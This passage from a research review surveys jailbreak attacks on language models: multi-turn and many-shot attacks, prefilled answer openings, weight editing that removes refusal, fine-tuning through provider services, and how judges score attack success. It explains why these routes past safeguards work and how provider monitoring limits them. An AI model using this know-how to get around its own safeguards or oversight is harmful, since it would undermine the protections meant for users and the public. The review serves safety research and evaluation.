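Multi-turn attacks have the clearest evidence of still working. They succeeded on open-weight models at the end of 2025 and on proprietary models in May 2026, though the best-defended proprietary models resisted most of the time. Repeated attempts remain a threat wherever each attempt has some chance of success, but that chance has fallen on some systems. In Franco's tests of old, fixed alterations, it was 0.17% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 16% and 4%, but the real figures are probably lower because successes tend to cluster on a few requests. There is good evidence on many-shot jailbreaking up to 2024, but little since then on the strongest models.

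None of these studies measured the effect of a provider monitoring an account over time. A provider can't monitor an open-weight model that the attacker has downloaded, but on a hosted system, monitoring limits the number of attempts, k. If a provider blocks an account after five suspicious attempts, a 1% chance per attempt gives the attacker about a 5% chance of success, compared with 63% over 100 attempts. The attacker can open more accounts, but each one takes time and may leave traces that connect it to the others.

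Monitoring works best on models that already resist jailbreaks, because attackers have to send them more messages. In Young's test, GPT-OSS 20B received about 80 messages per request, which a provider would almost certainly notice, while Mistral Large 3 typically received one. Account records can also show refusals that are missing from the finished conversation. When a model refuses a step in Crescendo, the attacker deletes that message and sends a reworded version, but the provider's logs still contain the refusal.

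Account monitoring adds little protection against many-shot jailbreaking because the whole attack fits in one message. The provider has to catch it by checking the prompt before the model answers, though a prompt with hundreds of harmful examples is easy to spot.

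## Control of the answer's opening or of the weights

A company that hosts a model decides whether users may write the beginning of the model's answer and whether they may train the model further. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both. Attacks that use this access worked on small models in 2023 and still work on some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Whether they work on a closed model depends largely on what its provider allows.

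### How a supplied opening works

A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the request and the answer so far. Some interfaces let the user write the start of the answer, which is called prefilling. Developers have ordinary uses for it, such as starting an answer with an opening bracket so that the model will probably continue with structured data instead of a polite introduction. In a prefill attack, the user writes the start of a harmful answer.

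Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, express the difference in terms of probabilities. Normally the model chooses its first token, y₁, from

P(y₁ | x)

where x is the request. If the attacker has already written k tokens, a₁ to aₖ, the model makes its first choice from

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, a₁ … aₖ)

Refusal training makes a model very likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the answer, and a refusal is much less likely to follow an agreeable opening. Wei and colleagues got a similar effect on GPT-4 by asking for an agreeable opening, and GCG searches for a suffix that makes one likely.

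### Refusal in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which have had no refusal training. On 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time.

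The team then began the base models' answers with refusal phrases. Without such a phrase, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. With one, it did so for 2.1% to 16.4% of them, depending on the phrase. A developer could therefore make a model look fairly safe just by teaching it to start its answers with a refusal phrase.

To see whether developers had in effect done this, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base versions at each position in a set of harmful answers:

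D(k) = KL( P_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

Here y₁ to yₖ₋₁ are the tokens of the harmful answer so far, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. D was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. So several tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next token much as a model without refusal training would. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer, the rate at which the chat models continued it rose from near zero to over 50%.

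The usual training methods make this shortcut likely. People who write example answers don't write refusals that start halfway through a set of bomb instructions. Preference training scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning for the training to correct.

Qi and colleagues tested this account by adding the missing training examples, in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Models trained on these examples were often better at resisting supplied openings, optimised suffixes and repeated sampling. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar link. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, models trained with its method avoided unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as models given standard preference training. The models trained with its method also resisted prefill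 attacks better.

### Prefill attacks on newer open-weight models

Qi and colleagues tested small models, but the weakness has persisted in much larger ones. Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tested 50 open-weight models from six developers with 179 clearly harmful requests, many of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two AI judges had to agree that an answer gave substantial practical help, and neither judge saw the supplied opening. Nobody checked whether the instructions were correct.

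The attacker could try 23 kinds of opening in five versions each, or 115 attempts per request. With all 115 attempts, the success rate was close to 100% on nearly all of the six large, recent models that the study compared most closely. It was 75% on the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Most of the six resisted much better when the team sent the plain request 115 times instead, though DeepSeek-R1 still gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Within most model families, the number of parameters made little difference. The main exception was Qwen3-2507 Thinking, whose larger versions were more vulnerable.

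Simple openings now fail most of the time. Across the six models, a general phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, and one that also named the subject succeeded on 47.1%. A more elaborate kind of opening was the most effective, at 73.7%. A researcher who tested only a phrase like "sure" would wrongly conclude that developers had largely fixed the problem.

For models that reason before answering, the attack's success can depend on which part of the output the attacker begins. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B gave harmful help on only 25% of requests when the attacker wrote the start of its reasoning, but on at least 99% when the attacker skipped the reasoning and wrote the start of the final answer. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 96.2% by between 10 and 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. An opening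 tailored to GPT-OSS avoided most of that loss.

Several other models wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes, since a user who runs the model can read the reasoning. The late refusals suggest that these models can still recognise a harmful request after they have started to comply with it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that signs of harm in a model's internal state became clearer as a harmful answer grew longer, but they appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. The start of a final answer may likewise give refusal training another chance to take effect.

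*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports the most recent test, on an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers supplied the opening of the answer, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The weakness appeared in every threat domain they tested.

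The 99.4% is the top of a range, but it is more striking than the near-perfect scores from the February study. Those scores allowed for many different openings per request, whereas the team used the same short text every time on Kimi. An attacker who has that text needs no further skill. Many early open models had high success rates because they had hardly any refusal training, but the 0.3% figure rules out that explanation here.

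Hosting a model doesn't prevent the attack if the interface accepts prefilled answers. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported a 99.6% success rate for prefilling on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API.

### What closed providers allow

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling for fixing the format of an answer and keeping Claude in character during role-play, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page of its developer documentation from the time of the Claude 3 models. In later documentation, with example code for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ruled out prefilling when the model was set to think at length before answering. Anthropic knew of the safety problem by then, since its May 2025 system card, the safety report published with Claude Opus 4, had a section on "jailbreak and prefill susceptibility".

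Anthropic dropped prefilling from new Claude models in early 2026. The February 5 entry in its *Claude Platform release notes*, which introduces Claude Opus 4.6, states that the model does not support prefilling but gives no reason. A week earlier, the company had finished testing structured outputs, which give developers another way to get answers in a fixed format. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice to users of its software for building AI agents, reports that the restriction applies to Claude 4.6 and later models, including when customers reach them through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

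OpenAI took the stricter position earlier. A reply on its behalf in a developer forum thread about GPT-4o, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, ruled out offering prefilling because "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Ted Sanders of OpenAI made the same point on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, he urged Anthropic to disable the feature too and hoped that all the major providers would do so.

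According to the reply to Sanders, one reason Anthropic still allowed prefilling was that it thought its Constitutional Classifiers were robust to it. This defence is reasonable in principle, because a classifier can judge a harmful answer no matter who wrote its first line. But it protects only the subjects the classifier covers, whereas removing prefilling prevents the attack on every subject.

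Neither company's decision shows that its models have stopped continuing harmful openings. The interface for Claude Opus 4.6 rejects prefilled answers from outside researchers, so a success rate of zero in their tests would result from that rejection and would not show how the model would have continued the answers.

### Removing refusal from the weights

An attacker with access to a model's parameters can remove its tendency to refuse and then ask for help in plain language. In 2023, researchers found that fine-tuning, a short period of further training, could do this to chat models at very little cost. Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B to see how it worked. The original chat model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests, and the rate rose to 22.4% after two training updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

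The largest changes were again in the first few tokens of the answer. If refusal depends mainly on how the answer opens, a few updates that change the opening can undo most of the model's refusal behavior. Several teams had also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusal, so a customer might damage a model's safeguards unintentionally.

Arditi and colleagues showed that a small edit to the weights, which removes the refusal direction, can have the same effect without further training. Users have since published many models edited this way, which they call "abliterated". *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), published in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, treated these models as a terrorism problem.

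The finding also holds on larger models from 2025. Struppek and colleagues sent each of their 179 requests five times to edited versions of three models, without supplying the opening of the answer. At least one of the five answers was harmful for 98.3% of requests on GPT-OSS 120B, 91.6% on Qwen3-Next Instruct and 78.2% on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

These rates are close to those for prefilling, but the quality of the answers differed. GPT-5.2, as judge, preferred the edited model's answers to the prefilled ones in 85.8% of comparisons for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for the Thinking version. For GPT-OSS 120B, it preferred the prefilled answers 86.9% of the time. Editing may have reduced that model's general ability, though the comparison was preliminary and relied on a single AI judge.

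### Fine-tuning through a provider's interface

Several companies let customers fine-tune closed models without seeing the parameters. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private copy on them. Most early results came from open models or from services with weak checks, so they provide little evidence about current services that screen the uploaded data.

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then allowed customers to fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They scored answers to 60 harmful requests on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully helpful), so the scores reflect quality as well as willingness. Their most effective attack raised scores to nearly 1 on all the models. It got past the training-data screening used by OpenAI and by Amazon, which hosted the Claude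 model. Google's service had no such screening.

The fine-tuned models also kept most of their ability. Three of the four OpenAI models tested scored about as well as before on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, while GPT-4.1 mini lost some accuracy. Fine-tuning is worse for defenders than many of the prompt-based attacks in *The Jailbreak Tax*, because a fine-tuned model no longer has to work around its refusal training while it solves the problem.

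Murphy and colleagues found that newer models were in several cases more vulnerable to fine-tuning than older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was much easier to change than Gemini 1.5 Flash. They tested too few models to establish a general trend, and the companies' data and training services may have changed along with the models. But the results don't support the hope that more advanced models will resist fine-tuning on their own.

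The study covers frontier developers better than frontier models. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, was a small model from March 2024, and Anthropic retired it from its own API in April 2026. A company can limit the danger by offering only weaker models for fine-tuning, screening the data more strictly, or testing each private copy before the customer can use it. Murphy and colleagues recommend that companies assume the safeguards will fail completely and check before release that the model still could not cause severe harm.

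### Tamper resistance

Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive fine-tuning and other changes to a model's parameters. Researchers have proposed many methods, but when Murphy and colleagues reviewed them in 2025, none had proved robust. TamperBench, a benchmark released in February 2026, tests how well models' safety holds up under such changes. A common test matters because a defence that survives one fine-tuning method may fail against another.

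Researchers have made more progress on defences that rely on control of the training process. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method that limits how far the first few tokens of an answer can shift, and it preserved more of the model's refusal training. A company could use this method in its own fine-tuning service, but the method doesn't protect a downloaded model, because the attacker chooses how to train it. An attacker who runs the model can also switch off any defence that monitors its internal state.

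Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker gains less by removing its refusals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. Removing such data can make a model less useful to defenders, since much of what helps an attacker break into a system helps a defender secure it.

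For closed models, the most dependable fix so far has been to restrict the interface. When a provider stops accepting prefilled answers or withdraws a fine-tuning service, no user can carry out the attacks that relied on that feature, even if the model is still vulnerable to them. The attacks would become possible again if the provider restored the feature or an intruder stole the weights.

The developer of an open-weight model has to fix the weakness before release. DeepSeek could disable prefilling on its own servers, but as Struppek and colleagues point out, nobody can patch copies that users have already downloaded. A later version may be safer, but people can keep using the vulnerable one. Products built on the released model can also be exposed. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that private models fine-tuned from an open one inherit some of its vulnerability to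 jailbreaks.

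## Old attacks re-run with stricter scoring

A success rate near 100%, like those for prefill attacks, is only as reliable as the judge that scored it. Many papers from 2023 claimed equally high rates but used much cruder scoring than the prefill studies. Researchers later re-ran the old attacks with better judges, partly to learn how many of the early successes were real.

### Four ways to score an answer

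The simplest judge checks an answer against a list of refusal phrases and counts it as a success if it contains none of them. Zou and colleagues scored GCG this way. The check is fast and always gives the same verdict for the same answer, but it can count nonsense as a success. It can also miss a real success if the model apologises and then helps anyway.

A moderation classifier looks for harmful content. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that an answer may be toxic without doing what the user asked, and a dangerous answer may use neutral language. HarmBench's classifier handles both cases better because its developers trained it to compare each answer with the specific behaviour requested.

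A general language model can also act as the judge, either giving one overall verdict or following a rubric that splits the decision into parts. Stories, code and other formats used in the jailbreak can cause it to score responses incorrectly. It also can't determine whether instructions would work in practice.

Researchers test all these judges against human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. People make mistakes too, and their labels depend on what they were told to count. For example, Yong and colleagues used hand labels to measure a 43% success rate on GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and found the full answers generally vacuous or incoherent.

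A judge's errors can distort a comparison even if its overall accuracy is good. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the expected result as:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures. If the true rate is 60%, the measured rate would be 56%, which is close. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate would be almost 6%. False positives therefore matter most for models that resist attacks well.

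The judge's error rates can also differ between models. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models have the same true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual way of answering safely as harmful.

### StrongREJECT and human judgement

StrongREJECT combines a list of 313 harmful requests with a rubric for scoring the answers. Souly and colleagues chose requests that the major providers all prohibit and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that labellers could check the answers. A language model applies the rubric:

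score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and the formula uses both ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores zero, as does an answer that complies but contains nothing useful.

To test the rubric, the team paid five people to rate answers to 60 of the requests under 17 jailbreaks until a budget of $2,500 ran out. This produced 1,361 rated answers. The answers came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and Dolphin, an open model whose developers had trained away its refusals. Souly and colleagues added Dolphin because an early look showed that few of the jailbreaks worked on the other three, and they needed some harmful answers to test the judges on. The results for six judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

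| Judge | Average bias | Average error | Correlation with human ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge (harmfulness score) | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| PAIR's judge (score for breaking safety rules) | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

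A positive bias means that the judge rated answers as more harmful than people did. The refusal-phrase judge overstated success by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order on GPT-3.5, the model used for the last column, so researchers could not have corrected its scores by subtracting a fixed amount. The moderation service's average error looks acceptable only because most answers were harmless; on answers that people rated as at least partly harmful, it was 0.761.

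Souly and colleagues then scored 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B with the full set of requests. Most scored well below their published success rates. On GPT-4o, only two methods averaged above 0.5. PAIR and a method based on persuasion were the most effective, and both use a language model to write the attack. But the models were still easy to break. An attacker who tried all the methods and kept the best answer to each request would have averaged 0.95 on GPT-4o.

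The scores were low because jailbreaks often failed to overcome refusal and, when they succeeded, often made the answer worse. To separate the two effects, the team ran the jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. The methods that were best at overcoming refusal in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. This was early evidence of the jailbreak tax, which has since shrunk on stronger models.

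### Disagreement among the better judges

Mu's September 2026 comparison independently supports the main result. It tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, and StrongREJECT and HarmBench came second and third on both. JADES came first, ahead of the judges that gave a single verdict. It breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, and it agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of answers in one set and 95.2% in the other.

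JADES still wrongly scored 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set and 3.9% in the other as successes. A measured success rate of a few per cent on a frontier model could therefore consist largely of scoring errors. The risk is smaller when the model refuses plainly, since plain refusals are easy to recognise.

One of the two sets came from *JailMeter*. It holds 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them an outright refusal, and people labelled 73 as successes. Mu applied StrongREJECT's rubric to these answers with a version of Qwen3.8-27B that doesn't refuse, and the model's verdicts matched the human labels 93% of the time. But in *JailMeter*'s own test of the rubric on the same answers, GPT-4o mini identified only about a quarter of the successes, and GPT-5.1 identified none.

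*JailMeter* suggests that more capable models apply a strict rubric too strictly. Or some judges may have refused to score the harmful text, which is why Mu chose a model that doesn't refuse. Either way, a rubric validated with one model may not work with another, so a study that uses "StrongREJECT" should also name the model that applied it.

A judge can have high accuracy without detecting any successful jailbreaks. In the same test, a judge that combined refusal phrases with Llama Guard found none of the 73 successes but was 78% accurate, because the other 257 answers were failures.

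### Eight attacks and three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the choice of judge can change a comparison of attacks. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. They used refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. Averaged over the three models, the success rates were:

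| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (evolutionary search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
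| Average | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translating requests into low-resource languages ranked first among the attacks when answers were scored by refusal phrases, but last when they were scored with the rubric. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna answers that the classifier had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model took translation to be its task. Scoring by refusal phrases counts such answers as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they give no help.

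The 2023 result for GPT-4 could still be correct despite the 2.7%, because GPT-4 could read some Zulu and Scots Gaelic, while models with 7 or 8 billion parameters probably understand these languages much less well. Stricter scoring removed the false successes, but the small models may have been unable to produce real ones. A fair check of the original claim would apply the rubric to GPT-4's saved answers.

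The rubric was not always the strictest scoring method. The classifier counted none of the DeepInception answers as successes, while the rubric counted more than a third. For the attack that puts harmful examples in the prompt, checking for refusal phrases gave a slightly lower success rate than the rubric, so the phrase list probably missed some real successes. The researchers didn't check the rubric's scores against independent human labels. Qwen3-30B also helped to write or guide the persuasion and PAIR attacks, so it was partly scoring its own work on those.

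### The number of attempts

The same study changed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna without changing the judge. Under the original settings, DeepInception got one answer per request and succeeded 32% of the time, while rewriting could use up to 25 answers and succeeded 64% of the time. When the researchers gave DeepInception five answers and limited rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also left rewriting with fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

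Chouldechova and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in a well-known 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. It reported that varying a model's sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words, succeeded 89% of the time on Llama-2-13B, compared with 31% for GCG. But the 89% counted the best of 392 answers to each request, while the 31% counted only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 models, the success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% under most settings, so most of the apparent gain came from the extra tries.

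They also asked Llama-2-7B the questions from *JailbreakRadar* without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers very random. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in *JailbreakRadar* had reached 88% on this model with a similar number of tries, though with a different judge. Elaborate jailbreaks may therefore add little over repeating the plain question.

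Some of those questions should not have counted as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten about political activities and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Scoring on such a list would overstate harm even if it perfectly identified which questions the model answered.

### Older attacks on newer models

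*JailMeter* applied a strict standard to a longer series of models. Its judge first removes anything in the answer irrelevant to the original request, then checks whether the rest fully answers that request. On the 330 labelled answers, the full version of the judge matched the human labels 97% of the time, and a smaller, cheaper version 95%. The same team built the judge and the test set, which may have raised these figures.

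The team used the smaller version to score 11 attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models, arranged by release date. The attacks were generally less successful on newer models, most clearly within a single family, which the researchers attribute to better safety training. Some small models also had low scores, but often because they couldn't follow the more complicated attacks. A low score is therefore better evidence of effective refusal training on a recent GPT model than on an old 7-billion-parameter model, which may have failed to follow the attack.

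Several attacks also scored far below their published rates, mostly methods that restate a request, split it up or keep revising it. After enough changes, the prompt may no longer match the original request. The model then answers, and a lenient judge records a success even though the answer doesn't contain the information the attacker wanted.

The drop in attack success on newer models may overstate how much safer they had become. The team generated the attack prompts with Llama-2-7B or GPT-4o mini and apparently reused them on all 12 targets. Methods such as PAIR are meant to adapt to the target model's replies, so reused prompts lose that advantage.

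### Attacks rebuilt from their papers

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the sceptical results. It used AI agents to turn published papers into working attacks. One agent planned the program, another wrote it, and a third checked it against the plan. The agents could also consult the original code for 22 of the 30 attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight.

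Fang and colleagues first ran each attack under conditions as close as possible to those in its paper, including the same target model and, where feasible, the same judge. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points above the published rates. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below to 20 above, with a typical gap of 5.7 points. The team made an extra attempt to improve an attack when it fell more than 10 points short, but not when it scored too high. This one-sided correction raised the average, probably by about two points.

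The published numbers were therefore mostly repeatable, but they aren't necessarily valid, since a re-run with the same lenient judge will repeat its mistakes. Such a re-run rules out invented or accidental results better than it rules out inflated ones.

A re-test can easily make an attack look weaker than it is. Fang and colleagues compared versions of five attacks built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and the code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. Papers often leave out details such as default settings and when to retry. Maple and colleagues also failed to reproduce some published rates for the MLCommons benchmark.

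The team then ran all 30 attacks on the same ten models, with AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the only judge. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The strongest attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on up to eight models. Twenty attacks succeeded at least 50% of the time on six or more models.

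The averages for individual models differ greatly:

| Target model | Average over 30 attacks | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | No attack below 50% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% | |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | From 0% to 94%; six attacks at 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | Half the attacks at 0%, but one at 82% |

On GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test, TAP and DeepInception, both from 2023, failed completely. Two versions of an attack from October 2025 succeeded 94% and 90% of the time. One attack from June 2025 also scored zero, so age was not the only factor.

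No type of attack was best on every model. On GPT-4, methods that adjust the prompt to the target's replies scored 71.5%, while methods that generate many variants and keep the best scored 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order was reversed, with the adjusting methods at 26.8% and the many-variant methods at 50.9%. Attacks disguised as code or another structured format averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 but 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. An attack's rank on one old model is therefore a poor guide to its rank on a new one.

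### Four older attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol

He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, re-ran four published attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. The attacks were PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking, PANDAS (a refinement of many-shot), and NINJA, which also builds a long context around the request. On 50 AdvBench requests, none of the attacks succeeded, whether GPT-4 or Llama Guard was the judge. On 80 HarmBench requests, PAIR succeeded on three, NINJA on two, and the other two attacks on none.

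OpenAI's filters blocked the many-shot and PANDAS prompts on the HarmBench requests before the model received them. The scores of zero are therefore evidence about the filters and don't show whether the model would have resisted. They are still useful because attackers who use the same interface face the same filters.

Zero successes in 50 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. PAIR was also limited to only three parallel searches of up to five rounds each. He and Li included the older attacks for comparison with their own, so they had little reason to adapt them. The result is good evidence that these attacks no longer work as published, but weaker evidence that nobody could get them working again.

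### Why the results are compatible

PAIR appears in most of these studies, always with AdvBench requests in the results below, so it shows how the same attack can produce such different numbers:

| Study | Target model | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 62% |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 64% |
| *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* | Vicuna-7B | Refusal phrases | 96% |
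| *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* | Vicuna-7B | Rubric | 34% |
| *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* | Llama-2-7B | Refusal phrases | 88% |
| *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* | Llama-2-7B | Rubric | 8% |
| He and Li | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-4 and Llama Guard | 0% |

Re-running the attack with the same target and judge gives almost exactly the published success rate. On Llama 2, changing only the judge lowers the rate from 88% to 8%. The choice of judge doesn't explain the zero on GPT-5.6 Sol, because GPT-4 judged the original successes too. The most likely cause is the newer system's defences, with the smaller search contributing.

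The high scores in *Jailbreak Foundry* fit this pattern. Most of its ten models date from 2023 to early 2025, and many of its attacks are newer than the models they broke. Its figure of "up to eight of ten" also describes only the best attacks. *JailMeter* instead describes the general trend for 11 attacks under a stricter standard, and He and Li tested four older attacks on a later system. A model can block nearly all attacks from 2023 and still be vulnerable to a very recent one.

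How many of the early successes were real depends heavily on how each paper scored them, so no single figure applies to all of them. In the October 2026 study, the average fell from 68.3% when scored by refusal phrases to 26.8% when scored with the rubric, so early rates based on refusal phrases are not very trustworthy unless someone has read the answers. Rates from a HarmBench-style classifier or a careful rubric are much closer to human judgement. To correct an old result, researchers need the original answers and a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the logged data from earlier work were not enough for their reanalysis. They also found that papers often don't make clear how their success rates were calculated.

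## Whether larger or more capable models resist better

Attacks from 2023 generally do worse on newer models, which also tend to be larger and more capable. Early evidence was against the idea that greater size or capability itself protects a model. Later studies make the answer less clear, partly because some attacks work only on a model capable enough to follow them.

### HarmBench's result

In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues used four attacks to compare models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that size made no difference within a family. Success rates differed greatly between families, so they concluded that a developer's training data and methods matter far more than the number of parameters. Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models were somewhat harder to break, but they compared only three sizes.

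An experiment in the same paper supports the point about training. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a pool of GCG suffixes, which they updated as the model learned. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% on Llama 2 13B, which is almost twice as large. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP.

The one exception to the result on size was requests for copyrighted text, where attacks succeeded more often on the largest models. These attacks counted as successful only if the model produced the actual text, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller models could not. HarmBench's usual rule, which counts a clear attempt as a success, largely hides such differences in ability. Under a stricter rule, larger models might therefore prove more vulnerable simply because they are better at doing what the attacker wants.

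### Classifiers of very different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, covered a much wider range of sizes. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia is a family of research models trained on the same public data. To compare such different models fairly, they turned most of them into classifiers, which only choose between two labels.

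The six classification tasks included spotting spam, telling whether a film review was positive and checking whether two passwords matched. The attacker added a short string to the text, and the attack counted as a success only if the model chose the right label without the string and the wrong one with it.

Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one about 50 times smaller. Size made no visible difference when models compared the lengths of two words. The Qwen2.5 results were similarly mixed.

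Howe and colleagues then gave the classifiers adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model, adds the successful and unsuccessful attacks to its training data with the correct labels, and repeats the process. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they still used more computing power in total because each round takes more on a larger model. Larger models also resisted better when the attacker moved the string to a slightly different place in the text, though no model resisted reliably when the string came at the beginning.

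To compare attack with defence, the team measured how much computing power an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time. The relationship was roughly

A = c × D^s

where A is the attacker's computing power, D is the amount the defender spends on adversarial training, and c and s are constants for a given model. In every size tested, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled D would force the attacker to raise A by only about 41%. An attacker who also doubled their spending would come out ahead. But c was higher for larger models, so attacks on them started from a higher cost. If this trend continued, a large enough model would eventually cost more to attack than to defend. That is an extrapolation from fairly small models, and Howe and colleagues present it as one.

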